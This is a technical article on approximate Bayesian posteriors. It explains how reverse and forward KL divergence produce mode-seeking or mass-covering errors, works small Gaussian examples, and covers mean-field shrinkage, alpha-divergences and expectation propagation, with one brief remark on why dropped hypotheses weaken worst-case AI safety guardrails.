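# Mode-seeking and mass-covering errors in approximate Bayesian posteriors

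## Approximate posteriors and the two directions of KL divergence

In Bayesian inference, an analyst assigns a probability to each competing hypothesis, works out how well each one predicted the data, and combines the two into a revised distribution called the posterior. For most models of practical size, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so statisticians and machine learning researchers use a simpler distribution and adjust it to be as close to the posterior as they can. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure is asymmetric, meaning that its value depends on which of the two distributions comes first, and the order chosen has a large effect on which errors the simpler distribution makes.

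### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a greenhouse thermometer shows frost three nights in a row, and the owner can think of three explanations. A failing heater would cause a frost reading on 80 per cent of nights, a faulty thermometer would give one at random on 50 per cent, and a vent left ajar would cause one on 10 per cent. The owner's prior, which is the set of probabilities given to these explanations before the three nights, was 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

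The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of the observed data if that explanation is true. If the nights are independent given the explanation, the three likelihoods are 0.8³ = 0.512, 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.1³ = 0.001. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1024, 0.0750 and 0.0002, which add up to 0.1776. Dividing by that total gives the posterior: 0.577 for the heater, 0.422 for the thermometer and 0.001 for the vent.

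To predict the fourth night's reading, the owner averages the three explanations' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. This gives a posterior predictive probability of 0.577 × 0.8 + 0.422 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.67 for another frost reading. The owner would have predicted 0.8 using only the heater explanation, or 0.5 using only the thermometer explanation.

The total, 0.1776, is the normalizing constant Z, also called the evidence. Computing it for three explanations takes two additions, but in general Z is a sum or integral over every hypothesis, which can quickly become impractical to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of a model that sorts n data points into K clusters with unknown centres. Each way of assigning points to clusters contributes one term to the sum. Each term is easy to compute, but there are Kⁿ of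 them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 3 clusters and 100 points.

### Fitting a stand-in

One way to avoid the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long chain of samples whose distribution converges to the posterior, though this may take a great deal of computing. Variational inference is usually faster but is not guaranteed to converge to the posterior. The analyst picks a set of manageable distributions, called the variational family, and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior p. This q is the approximate posterior. Blei and colleagues would use MCMC on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, and variational inference to fit a model of text to a billion documents.

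"Closest" needs a definition, and KL divergence supplies two. For hypotheses h,

KL(q||p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)]

KL(p||q) = Σ p(h) log [p(h) / q(h)]

with integrals in place of sums when the hypotheses form a continuum. The upper line is reverse KL, an average of the log ratio over hypotheses drawn from the approximation. The lower line is forward KL, an average over hypotheses drawn from the true posterior. Neither is ever negative.

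The greenhouse example shows how much the two directions can differ. Suppose the variational family contains only two candidates, one narrow and one wide. The figures below follow from the definitions and use natural logarithms.

| | Posterior | Narrow candidate | Wide candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing heater | 0.577 | 0.990 | 0.400 |
| Faulty thermometer | 0.422 | 0.009 | 0.300 |
| Open vent | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.300 |
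| Reverse KL to the posterior | 0 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| Forward KL from the posterior | 0 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| Predicted chance of frost on night four | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An analyst who minimizes reverse KL will pick the narrow candidate, and one who minimizes forward KL will pick the wide one. A single large term in each divergence explains the choice. The wide candidate gives the vent a probability of 0.3, while the posterior gives it about 0.0011. This mismatch adds 0.3 × log(0.3/0.0011), or about 1.68, to the reverse KL, but it barely affects the forward KL, which weights it by only 0.0011. The narrow candidate gives the thermometer too little probability. Forward KL weights the log ratio there by the posterior probability, 0.422, which adds about 1.63, while reverse KL weights it by the candidate's own probability, 0.009.

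So reverse KL is high when q puts mass where p has almost none, and forward KL is high when q leaves out a region where p has substantial mass. The thermometer is a dropped hypothesis under the narrow candidate, because it has substantial posterior probability but q gives it almost none. The vent is a spurious hypothesis under the wide candidate, because q gives it much more probability than the posterior does. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls these two errors false negatives and false positives, and calls reverse KL exclusive and forward KL inclusive. When a posterior has several separate peaks, or modes, these tendencies are called mode-seeking (reverse KL) and mass-covering (forward KL).

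Reverse KL also tends to understate the spread of a posterior with a single peak. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) posterior over two strongly correlated quantities, whose contours are long, thin, slanted ellipses. If q must treat the two quantities as independent, the best fit under reverse KL has the right centre but gives each quantity too small a variance, because a wider q would put mass beyond the sides of the ellipse, where the posterior has little. How much this matters depends on what the approximation is used for. Variational inference generally understates the posterior variance, but Blei and colleagues also cite several studies in which it lost little or no predictive accuracy.

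### Why reverse KL is the easy direction

Given these errors, the popularity of reverse KL might look odd. It has a computational explanation. Write p̃(h) for prior times likelihood, so that p(h) = p̃(h)/Z, and write E_q for an average over hypotheses drawn from q. Substituting into the definition of reverse KL gives

KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(h)] − E_q[log p̃(h)] + log Z.

The unknown Z appears only in the last term, which is the same for every q. An optimizer can therefore ignore it and maximize

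ELBO(q) = E_q[log p̃(h)] − E_q[log q(h)] = log Z − KL(q||p).

Since KL is never negative, this quantity cannot exceed log Z, the logarithm of the evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The analyst can estimate it by drawing hypotheses from q, which is chosen to be easy to work with, and evaluating the prior, the likelihood and q at each one. In the greenhouse example, the ELBO is −2.23 for the narrow candidate and −3.15 for the wide one. This gives the same ranking as reverse KL without computing the evidence, 0.1776.

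Forward KL splits differently:

KL(p||q) = E_p[log p(h)] − E_p[log q(h)].

The first term does not involve q, so minimizing forward KL means maximizing the average of log q(h) over the posterior. Replacing p by p̃/Z puts a factor 1/Z in front of that average, which does not change which q is best. But the average is still over the posterior, and the analyst has no samples from it. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) reports that among the f-divergences, a broad class of measures built from the ratio of two distributions, reverse KL is the only one whose objective does not require Z.

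An analyst can still use forward KL by drawing from q and weighting each draw by the ratio p/q, its importance weight. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) describes another method, which is to draw a hypothesis from the prior and then simulate a data set from it. The hypothesis is then an exact sample from the posterior for the simulated data. A network trained on many such pairs learns to output an approximate posterior for any data set, which is what "amortized inference" means.

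### Three causes of error

Both divergences are zero exactly when q equals p, so the choice of direction makes no difference if the variational family contains the posterior and the optimizer finds the global minimum. The errors in the table arose because neither candidate equaled p. In larger problems, the family may be too limited, the optimizer may not reach the global minimum, or the samples used to estimate the objective may miss part of the posterior. These causes are easy to confuse because each can produce a q with a missing peak.

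Minka gives an example that shows the effect of a limited family. Two yes-or-no unknowns always agree: both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation q is mean-field, so it treats the unknowns as independent. If q gives weight to both agreeing outcomes, it must also give some to the disagreeing ones, which the posterior rules out, and that makes reverse KL infinite. The best fit under reverse KL therefore puts all its probability on "both 1" and drops "both 0", which has probability 1/4. The best fit under forward KL matches the posterior probabilities of each unknown separately, with 1/4 for 0 and 3/4 for 1, but assigns 3/8 of its probability to outcomes that cannot happen. Minka concludes that neither approximation is inherently better and that the choice depends on what the user needs to preserve.

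The point about reverse KL holds well beyond two binary unknowns. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, studied posteriors made of two clumps in opposite corners of some pair of coordinates. They proved that every optimal mean-field fit puts most of its mass in one corner, and nearly all of it as the clumps separate. If the two clumps have equal weight, and each is a product of independent parts with all but a millionth of its probability in its own corner, their bound implies that q puts at most about 0.3 per cent of its mass in the neglected corner, though the true share is half. A better optimizer would not help, because the theorem describes the optimal fit.

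The fit is also unstable. When the clumps are completely separated and are again products, q puts all its mass on the heavier one, so raising one clump's weight from 49 to 51 per cent moves the whole approximation to it from the other. Changing the family does help. For two round Gaussians of equal weight on a diagonal, Sheng and colleagues show that rotating the axes by 45 degrees brings the target inside the family.

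But gradient descent on reverse KL can lose a peak even when the approximating family contains the target. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) used it to fit a mixture of two round Gaussians to a target of the same form, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Each target peak had a standard deviation of 1. With the target's centres 3.1 units from the origin, the fit could lose a peak. When the weights were free to move, one of them shrank to zero; when they were fixed at their correct values, both components could drift to the same peak. A normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, kept both peaks when the centres were 2.5 units from the origin but lost one at 3.1.

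Their mathematical analysis, which fixes the weights and keeps the centres at the correct distance from the origin, shows why the fit can miss a peak. When the peaks are separated by more than a critical distance, there is a stable stationary point with both components near one peak, and whether the fit ends there depends on where it starts. Sampling noise cannot explain the missing peak because the analysis uses exact gradients. Below the critical distance, the collapsed points are unstable and the fit does not settle at them, so reverse KL tends to be mode-seeking but is not always so.

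*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports similar evidence from larger models. Replacing a simple family with normalizing flows improved forward-KL fits substantially but reverse-KL fits only marginally. If the limited family had been the main cause of error in both cases, both should have improved substantially. The paper hypothesizes that reverse-KL training settles on one mode even when the family can represent several. The collapse that Soletskyi and colleagues derived in a simpler setting makes this plausible.

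Limited sampling is a separate problem. An optimizer usually estimates reverse KL from hypotheses drawn from the current q, so a peak with almost no probability under q rarely appears in the estimate. In the greenhouse example, a batch of 100 draws from the narrow candidate has about a 40 per cent chance of containing no hypothesis with a faulty thermometer. If q gives a peak a probability of one in a million, thousands of batches may contain no draw from it, and the estimated objective will look fine throughout. Forward KL has a similar problem when there are too few simulated pairs. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the amortization gap, but they also use the term when the network is too inflexible, so a reported gap does not by itself identify the cause.

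The distinction matters in practice because drawing more samples from q will not correct the error caused by a mean-field family, and using a richer family will not move an optimizer that has already converged on one mode.

### Covering modes and covering the truth

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. A fit covers all modes if it puts some probability on every peak of the posterior. Interval coverage is how often, over many data sets, a stated 90 per cent credible interval (a range to which q gives 90 per cent probability) contains the true value. A fit can have one without the other. For example, if q has a peak in every right place but makes each of them too narrow, its 90 per cent intervals may contain the true value less than 90 per cent of the time.

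The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose that, for every data set, 2 per cent of the posterior probability lies in a small peak well away from the rest, and that q omits this peak but gets everything else right. Then q's 90 per cent interval will contain the truth 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88 per cent, of the time. Few analysts would be alarmed by that, even though q has left out a whole hypothesis.

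Losing a hypothesis this way matters for AI safety because some proposed guardrails use the worst case over all hypotheses that remain plausible. These guardrails block an AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm in that worst case is too high. If the approximate posterior has dropped the true hypothesis, the worst case among the remaining ones may greatly understate the real danger.

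## Gaussian fits to two small posteriors

An analyst can compute a posterior over one or two unknowns exactly, find the best fit under each KL divergence, and compare each fit with the exact posterior. The two examples here are a posterior with two peaks and a posterior over two correlated unknowns, each fitted with a Gaussian. The calculations have no sampling noise, so any error comes from the objective or from the limits of the variational family.

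### One Gaussian and two peaks

Suppose an instrument measures the size of a quantity fairly well but cannot detect its sign. The posterior might then be an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The variational family is the set of all Gaussians, so every candidate has one peak.

Minimizing forward KL means maximizing the average of log q(z) over the posterior. For a Gaussian q with mean m and variance v,

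log q(z) = −½ log(2πv) − (z − m)²/(2v),

so the average depends on the posterior only through its mean and variance, and the best q copies both. The posterior mean is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each peak and 9 from the distance between the peaks and the centre. The forward-KL fit is therefore N(0, 10), and it is highest at a value where the posterior density is about 1/45 of its height at the peaks. The posterior puts 2.3 per cent of its probability between −1 and 1, while the fit puts 25 per cent there.

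For reverse KL, consider q = N(3, 1), which is the right-hand peak by itself. Wherever this q has appreciable mass, the posterior density is almost exactly half of q's, because the other half of the posterior's mass lies far to the left. The log ratio there is therefore close to log 2, and reverse KL is about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Reverse KL has a local minimum very near this q and another near N(−3, 1).

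It also has a third local optimum, a wide Gaussian at the centre. The table compares the three kinds of fit.

| Fit | Mean | Standard deviation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak only | 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Best fit at the centre under reverse KL | 0 | 2.74 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Best fit under forward KL | 0 | 3.16 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

So the best Gaussian on a single peak has a lower reverse KL than the best Gaussian at the centre, but only by 0.15 nats. An optimizer that starts with a wide q near 0 could stay there.

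Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, plotted reverse KL against the mean of q for the same kind of mixture. With peaks at ±10, the centre is a local maximum, and they conclude that the fit would settle on one of the peaks. With a fixed width of 1, the centre is also a local maximum for peaks at ±3. But if the width can vary, and a Gaussian at the centre has the best width for that position, the curvature of reverse KL with respect to its mean is 1 divided by its variance. This is always positive, so a small shift to either side makes the fit worse. This optimum becomes very poor as the peaks move apart. At ±10 its reverse KL is about 16 nats, while that of the fit to one peak is still only 0.69.

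The preference for one peak disappears when the peaks are close together. Reverse KL rewards q for being spread out and penalizes it for putting mass where the posterior density is low:

KL(q||p) = −(entropy of q) − E_q[log p(z)].

Entropy measures spread, and for a Gaussian it rises with the logarithm of the standard deviation. In the example with peaks at ±3, moving from one peak to the best fit at the centre raises entropy by 1.01 nats. But the move also puts mass in the gap between the peaks, which lowers the average of log p by 1.16 nats, so the sum of the two falls.

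When the peaks are at ±1.5, the density at the centre is 64 per cent of their height, so reverse KL penalises mass in the gap only slightly. A Gaussian spanning both peaks has 0.54 nats more entropy than one of unit width on a single peak, and its average log p is only 0.08 lower. Its reverse KL is 0.07 nats, against 0.53 for the fit on one peak. In Margossian and Saul's plot, reverse KL is also lowest at the centre when the component means are at ±1, although at that distance the two components have merged into a single flat-topped peak. The term "mode-seeking" therefore describes reverse KL only when the gap between the peaks is deep.

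### The price of dropping a hypothesis

The cost of log 2 is a special case of a general rule. Suppose one peak holds a share e of the posterior probability, and q leaves it out but is otherwise perfect. Then q equals p/(1 − e) on the remaining hypotheses, because their probabilities have to be scaled up to add to 1. The ratio q/p is the same everywhere q has mass, so

KL(q||p) = −log(1 − e).

This is log 2 for e = 0.5, and 0.01 nats for a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1 per cent. Neither the distance of the peak nor what the hypothesis implies affects the penalty.

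Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2 in either direction. Misplacing the mean of one unknown by 0.14 standard deviations so adds about 0.01 nats to the reverse KL divergence, as much as dropping a hypothesis with 1 per cent probability entirely. Minimizing reverse KL therefore does not favour keeping the hypothesis over placing the mean correctly.

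Forward KL penalizes q only mildly for giving a very small probability to something possible under the posterior, although the penalty is infinite if q gives it zero probability. The infinite penalty is the usual reason for thinking that forward KL offers much better protection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, write that forward KL heavily penalizes zero probability where the true process has mass, and so drives a model to cover all modes. But a Gaussian or a neural network with a smooth density hardly ever gives a hypothesis exactly zero probability, so the infinite penalty rarely applies.

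Let q give the hypothesis a probability of d instead of e, and let it scale the other hypotheses in proportion. Then

KL(p||q) = e log(e/d) + (1 − e) log[(1 − e)/(1 − d)].

The following figures are for a hypothesis whose posterior probability is 1 per cent.

| Probability under q | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.010 | 0.15 |
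| 0 | 0.010 | infinite |

If q gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a million, ten thousand times too low, the forward KL is about 0.08 nats. Misplacing one mean by 0.4 standard deviations, or each of 100 independent means by 0.04, gives the same divergence. Each further tenfold reduction in the hypothesis's probability adds only 0.023 nats, because the logarithm is multiplied by 0.01. The forward KL would not reach 1 nat until the probability under q had fallen to about 10⁻⁴⁶.

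Forward KL does have an advantage during optimization, because its gradient stays much larger than reverse KL's after q has dropped the hypothesis. If the optimizer adjusts the log-odds that q gives to the hypothesis, the slope of forward KL is d − e, so its size is the missing probability. When d is one in a million, that slope is −0.01, while the slope of reverse KL is about −0.000009, roughly a thousand times weaker. But even a slope of −0.01 is weak in a large model where many other errors compete for the same parameters.

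Forward KL favours fits that cover all of the posterior's mass, but a fit from a limited family can still miss a peak. For example, suppose a posterior has 99 per cent of its probability in N(0, 1) and 1 per cent in N(6, 1). The single Gaussian that minimizes forward KL matches the posterior's mean, 0.06, and variance, 1.36. It gives values above 4 a probability of 0.04 per cent, compared with 0.98 per cent under the posterior. The small peak widens the fit slightly but is still a dropped hypothesis, even though the optimizer has found the exact global minimum.

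Neither objective strongly protects an unlikely hypothesis. Both measure errors only in terms of probability, so a user who cares about a 1 per cent hypothesis because it would be disastrous if true has to account for that in some other way.

### Two correlated unknowns

The second posterior is a Gaussian over two unknowns, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Strong correlations like this are common between the slope and intercept of a straight-line fit, because a steeper line with a lower intercept can fit the same points almost as well. That correlation is negative, but the sign does not affect the variances below. The variational family consists of all Gaussians in which the two unknowns are independent.

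Both divergences place the centre of the fit correctly at 0. To find the variances under reverse KL, write Σ for the posterior's covariance matrix and Ψ for the diagonal covariance matrix of q. With n unknowns and matching means,

KL(q||p) = ½ [trace(ΨΣ⁻¹) − log det(ΨΣ⁻¹) − n].

Setting the derivative with respect to each variance to zero gives Ψᵢᵢ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. In the example, each diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so each variance under q is 0.19.

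This number is the variance that one unknown would have if the value of the other were known. The fit uses this variance even though the other value is also unknown.

The standard deviation under q is √0.19 = 0.436, so a nominal 95 per cent interval runs from −0.85 to 0.85. Under the true posterior, that range has a probability of only 61 per cent. If the model is right and the analyst repeats the procedure over many data sets with the same posterior covariance, about four in ten of the intervals will miss the true value.

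The forward-KL fit matches the mean and variance of each unknown, as it did in the two-peak example, so the interval for each unknown has the right coverage. But it gives too much probability to combinations of values that the data practically rule out. The two unknowns differ by more than 1.5 in 29 per cent of draws from the fit, while the posterior probability of such a difference is 0.08 per cent.

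| | Posterior | Reverse-KL fit | Forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each unknown | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of each when the other is known | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Variance of the sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Determinant of the covariance matrix | 0.19 | 0.036 | 1 |

The usual description of reverse KL as overconfident and forward KL as cautious does not hold for every quantity. The rows for the sum and the difference show that the reverse-KL fit overstates the uncertainty about the difference, and the forward-KL fit understates the uncertainty about the sum. A 95 per cent interval for the sum computed from the forward-KL fit would have about 85 per cent coverage.

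Each fit has a divergence of 0.83 nats under its own objective. For reverse KL, this is more than the 0.69 nats in the two-peak example, where the fit misses half of the posterior, so the value of the objective is a poor guide to how serious an error is.

### What a factorized fit must get wrong

A mean-field fit is also called factorized because its density is a product with one factor for each unknown. Margossian and Saul (2023) proved in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that the result for the correlated pair holds for any number of unknowns. If any unknowns in a Gaussian posterior are correlated, the factorized Gaussian that minimizes reverse KL understates the variance of at least one unknown and never overstates any. It also understates the entropy of the whole posterior.

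They worked out the case in which every pair of n unknowns has the same correlation c. The fitted variance, as a fraction of the true one, is

(1 − c)(1 + (n − 1)c) / (1 + (n − 2)c).

With c = 0.9, this is 0.19 for two unknowns and 0.11 for ten, and it approaches 0.10 as n grows. At that limit, a nominal 95 per cent interval has 46 per cent coverage.

Shrinking the variances lowers the entropy of q, but ignoring the correlations raises it, since independent unknowns can vary more freely than correlated ones. When all pairs of unknowns are equally correlated, these two effects nearly cancel in large problems, and the entropy gap per unknown falls towards zero. For 100 unknowns with a correlation of 0.9, the total gap is 2.9 nats, or 0.029 per unknown, though every variance is about ten times too small. For a Gaussian posterior, the entropy gap equals the minimized reverse KL, so an analyst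 who divided the objective by the number of unknowns would conclude that the fit was excellent.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, showed that changing the objective cannot remove the problem. If the posterior has any correlation, a factorized fit can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each unknown, the precision of each unknown, and the generalized variance. An unknown's precision is the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹, which for a Gaussian is 1 divided by the variance that remains when all the others are known. The generalized variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix and, for a Gaussian, carries the same information as the entropy. The theorem holds however the analyst chose q, and neither distribution has to be Gaussian.

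The correlated pair shows why. The variance of each unknown is the sum of two parts: the average variance left after learning the other unknown, and the variance of the prediction made from the other unknown. In the posterior these are 0.19 and 0.81. In a factorized fit the second part is always zero, because learning one unknown tells you nothing about the other. The fit's variance can therefore match either the posterior's remaining variance of 0.19 or its total variance of 1, but not both. The determinant of a factorized fit is the product of its variances, whereas correlation always makes the posterior's determinant smaller than the product of its variances.

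The fit matches the precisions under reverse KL and the variances under forward KL. Margossian and colleagues point out that Bayesian statisticians mostly report variances, so forward KL would serve them better if they could minimize it. They suggest that precisions may be more useful for tuning certain MCMC algorithms, but leave this to future work.

Outside the Gaussian case, the evidence is more mixed. Margossian and Saul (2023) fitted factorized Gaussians to six non-Gaussian targets, five of them posteriors from applied models. The fit sometimes overstated the variance of an individual unknown, but on average over the unknowns it understated the variance for all six targets. The sixth target was a mixture of well-separated Gaussians, and the fit collapsed onto one of them, so the shortfall in variance grows with the distance between the peaks. In the two-peak example above, the reverse-KL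 fit likewise has a variance of 1, while the posterior has a variance of 10.

Collecting more data does not remove the shrinkage. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) compared the fit in large samples with a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. The fit approaches a distribution with the same centre, but with only the diagonal part of that Gaussian's precision matrix. More data makes both distributions narrower, but if the correlation stays at 0.9, the variance under q stays at about a fifth of the correct value.

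### When reverse KL gets the centre right

The fits to the correlated pair had the correct mean under both divergences, and practitioners have often reported accurate means from variational inference even when the variances were poor. Margossian and Saul (2024) explain when to expect this. Suppose the posterior is symmetric about a point, so that its density is the same at equal distances on opposite sides, and its log density is concave, which rules out separate peaks. If the candidates are symmetric too, reverse KL has a unique minimum at the posterior mean, even if the fit is factorized and its tails are much too light.

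If the posterior has a stronger symmetry, with contours that are all ellipses of the same shape, and the family allows correlations, the minimum also has exactly the right correlation matrix, though its overall scale can be wrong. The proof works because, at the point of symmetry, contributions to the gradient from opposite sides cancel.

Real posteriors are rarely symmetric, so the result's practical value depends on how quickly it degrades. Margossian and Saul fitted a logistic regression with three coefficients and a symmetric prior. With no data, the posterior is the prior, and the fitted mean of a coefficient was correct. With 128 observations, the posterior was nearly symmetric and the fitted mean was accurate. With 4 observations, neither the prior nor the data dominated, so the posterior was lopsided and the fitted mean was inaccurate.

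In an epidemiological model with 102 unknowns and a nearly symmetric posterior, the average error in the means was 0.026 after dividing by the posterior standard deviation or the size of the mean, whichever is larger. The average error in the correlations was 0.017, but the covariance estimates were poor, with an average relative error of 5.3. For a crescent-shaped target without this symmetry, the error in the means was 0.25.

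Later papers have relaxed the conditions. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) covers posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their unknowns. An example is the funnel, a shape common in hierarchical models, where one unknown controls the spread of the rest. With a suitable family, reverse KL recovers the mean and correlations of the unknowns that are symmetrically distributed when the controlling one is fixed. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) gives a general theorem from which the earlier results on means and correlations follow.

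None of this helps with the two-peak posterior, which is symmetric about 0 but does not have a concave log density. Symmetry guarantees only that the centre is a stationary point of the divergence. That point can be a maximum, or a local minimum with a higher divergence than the one-peak fits. Even if the fit did recover the mean, its centre would lie between the peaks, at a value that is almost certainly wrong.

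### Alpha-divergences

An analyst need not choose between two extremes. Alpha-divergences form a scale with the two KL divergences at its ends. In the version that Margossian and colleagues use,

R_α(p||q) = E_q[(p/q)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1)), for α between 0 and 1.

This divergence approaches reverse KL as α approaches 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1. The quantity being averaged is the importance weight p/q raised to the power α. Increasing α widens the differences between the weights, so regions where q is much too low count for more.

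Both small posteriors can be solved along the whole scale. For the correlated pair, the fitted variance v satisfies

(αv + 1 − α)(1 − v) = 0.81(1 − α).

If q omits a hypothesis that has mass e under p, the ratio p/q is 1 − e wherever q has mass. The divergence is then [1 − (1 − e)^α] / (α(1 − α)), which is close to e/(1 − α) when e is small.

| α | Variance of each unknown in the pair | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Cost of dropping a 1% hypothesis entirely |
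|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.19 | 61% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 63% | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 80% | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 94% | 0.10 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1 | 95% | infinite |

The penalty for removing a hypothesis is infinite only at the end of the scale, α = 1. At α = 0.9 the intervals for the pair are nearly right, yet removing a 1 per cent hypothesis adds only 0.1 to the divergence. An intermediate α can still change which fit is best when the peaks are large. For the mixture with peaks at ±3, the divergence at α = 0.5 is 1.16 for N(3, 1) and 0.57 for N(0, 10), so N(0, 10) is the better fit, whereas N(3, 1) is better under reverse KL.

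For Gaussian posteriors and factorized Gaussian fits, Margossian and colleagues proved that as α rises, none of the fitted variances falls and at least one increases. They also proved that exactly one α gives the correct entropy. In two dimensions this α is 0.5, because the equation above then gives v² = 0.19, the determinant of the true covariance matrix. In larger problems it depends on the number of unknowns and the strength of the correlations.

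They then checked the predicted order on six targets, five of them non-Gaussian. The entropies of the fits followed it on all six, but the variances did so on only three. They had to take the means and variances for the forward-KL fits from long MCMC chains, so these fits required solving the inference problem by another method first.

Papers define α differently, so anyone who takes a value from one should check its definition first. In *Tightening Bounds for Variational Inference by Revisiting Perturbation Theory*, Bamler, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe a version that averages (p̃/q)^(1−α), where p̃ is prior times likelihood. This reverses the scale, so the reverse-KL end is at α = 1. Their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in the table, and the fitted variance in the pair would be 0.21 instead of 0.91. The names of the KL divergences also vary. Margossian and Saul (2023) call KL(p||q) "reverse",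 while most authors call it forward KL.

Intermediate values of α are also harder to optimize. Bamler and colleagues explain that the logarithm of p̃/q tends to grow in proportion to model size. The ELBO uses that logarithm directly, so its estimates stay fairly stable. An alpha-divergence uses its exponential, so a few draws with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. This slowed optimization in their experiments. Margossian and colleagues had the same difficulty and ran α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 only on low-dimensional targets, using 10,000 draws from q at every step.

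Bamler and colleagues propose a compromise that replaces the exponential with a polynomial in the logarithm. The simplest version beyond the ELBO uses a cubic polynomial. In their tests, it understated posterior variances less than the ELBO did, and its gradients were noisier than the ELBO's but less noisy than the alpha-divergence's.

All these methods still average over draws from q, so they can miss a peak just as reverse KL can. If q has converged to N(3, 1), only about one draw in 3.5 million will fall below −2, where most of the other peak lies.

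## Expectation propagation on a classification problem

Fitting a Gaussian by forward KL means matching the posterior's mean and variance, but in most models the analyst can compute neither. Expectation propagation (EP) instead uses a series of smaller calculations, each of which adds one piece of evidence to an approximate posterior. The method dates from 2001, and *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2013) describes the algorithm.

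The posterior over an unknown x is proportional to a product of factors: the prior, and one likelihood for each observation. EP gives every awkward factor a Gaussian stand-in, flat at first, and takes q to be the product of the prior and the stand-ins. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an observation and divide q by its stand-in. The result is the cavity distribution, a belief based on everything except that observation.
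2. Multiply the cavity by the observation's exact factor, which gives a hybrid distribution.
3. Make q the Gaussian with the hybrid's mean and variance.
4. Divide the new q by the cavity. The quotient is the observation's new stand-in.

The algorithm visits the observations in turn until the stand-ins stop changing, which according to Minka typically takes four or five passes.

### One update in numbers

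Suppose the current belief is N(0, 1) and the evidence is "x is positive", a factor equal to 1 above zero and 0 below. The hybrid is the right half of the bell curve at double height. Its mean is √(2/π) = 0.798 and its variance is 1 − 2/π = 0.363, so the new q is N(0.798, 0.363).

The new factor is the new q divided by the cavity, and dividing Gaussians subtracts their precisions. The new q has precision 1/0.363 = 2.75 and the cavity has precision 1, so the factor has precision 1.75. The products of precision and mean also subtract, so the factor's mean is 2.20/1.75 = 1.25. EP therefore treats "x is positive" as if it were a measurement of x that gave 1.25 with an error variance of 0.57. The new q still gives a probability of 9 per cent to negative values, which the evidence excludes.

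Step 3 is a forward-KL fit because it matches the hybrid's mean and variance, just as the global fit matches the posterior's. The hybrid has only one awkward factor, so its mean and variance can often be calculated from a formula. Reverse KL would be useless here because every Gaussian puts some mass below zero, where the half bell curve has none, which makes the divergence infinite.

### Why the local fits do not add up to a global one

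The hybrid equals the true posterior only if the cavity is exact. The cavity is exact when there is only one non-Gaussian factor, and EP then gives the global forward-KL fit. With two non-Gaussian factors, each hybrid contains an approximation of the other factor, so EP minimizes the divergence from an approximate posterior.

Suppose a second source also reports that x is positive. The exact posterior stays the same, because multiplying by the same 0-or-1 factor a second time changes nothing, but EP processes the repeated factor as if it were new evidence.

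| | Mean | Variance | Forward KL from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gaussian | 0.798 | 0.363 | 0.187 |
| EP after one pass | 0.908 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| EP at convergence | 0.853 | 0.273 | 0.215 |

After one pass, the stand-ins for the two identical reports have precisions 1.75 and 1.05, which differ only because one report was processed first. Stopping there gives assumed-density filtering, an older method whose result depends on the order of the data. Minka designed EP's further passes to remove that dependence, and here they bring both precisions to 1.33. The converged fit still partly double-counts the repeated evidence, and its variance is 25 per cent too small. A method made entirely of forward-KL steps can therefore be overconfident.

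### Gaussian process classification

The size of this error depends on the model. The best-documented case is binary classification with a Gaussian process. Each input has a real latent value f, and the probability of the label +1 is Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. The prior over the latent values is a Gaussian in which the values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. Each label makes values of f with the wrong sign less probable but does not rule them out. The posterior has one peak, but with hundreds of labels it can be far from Gaussian.

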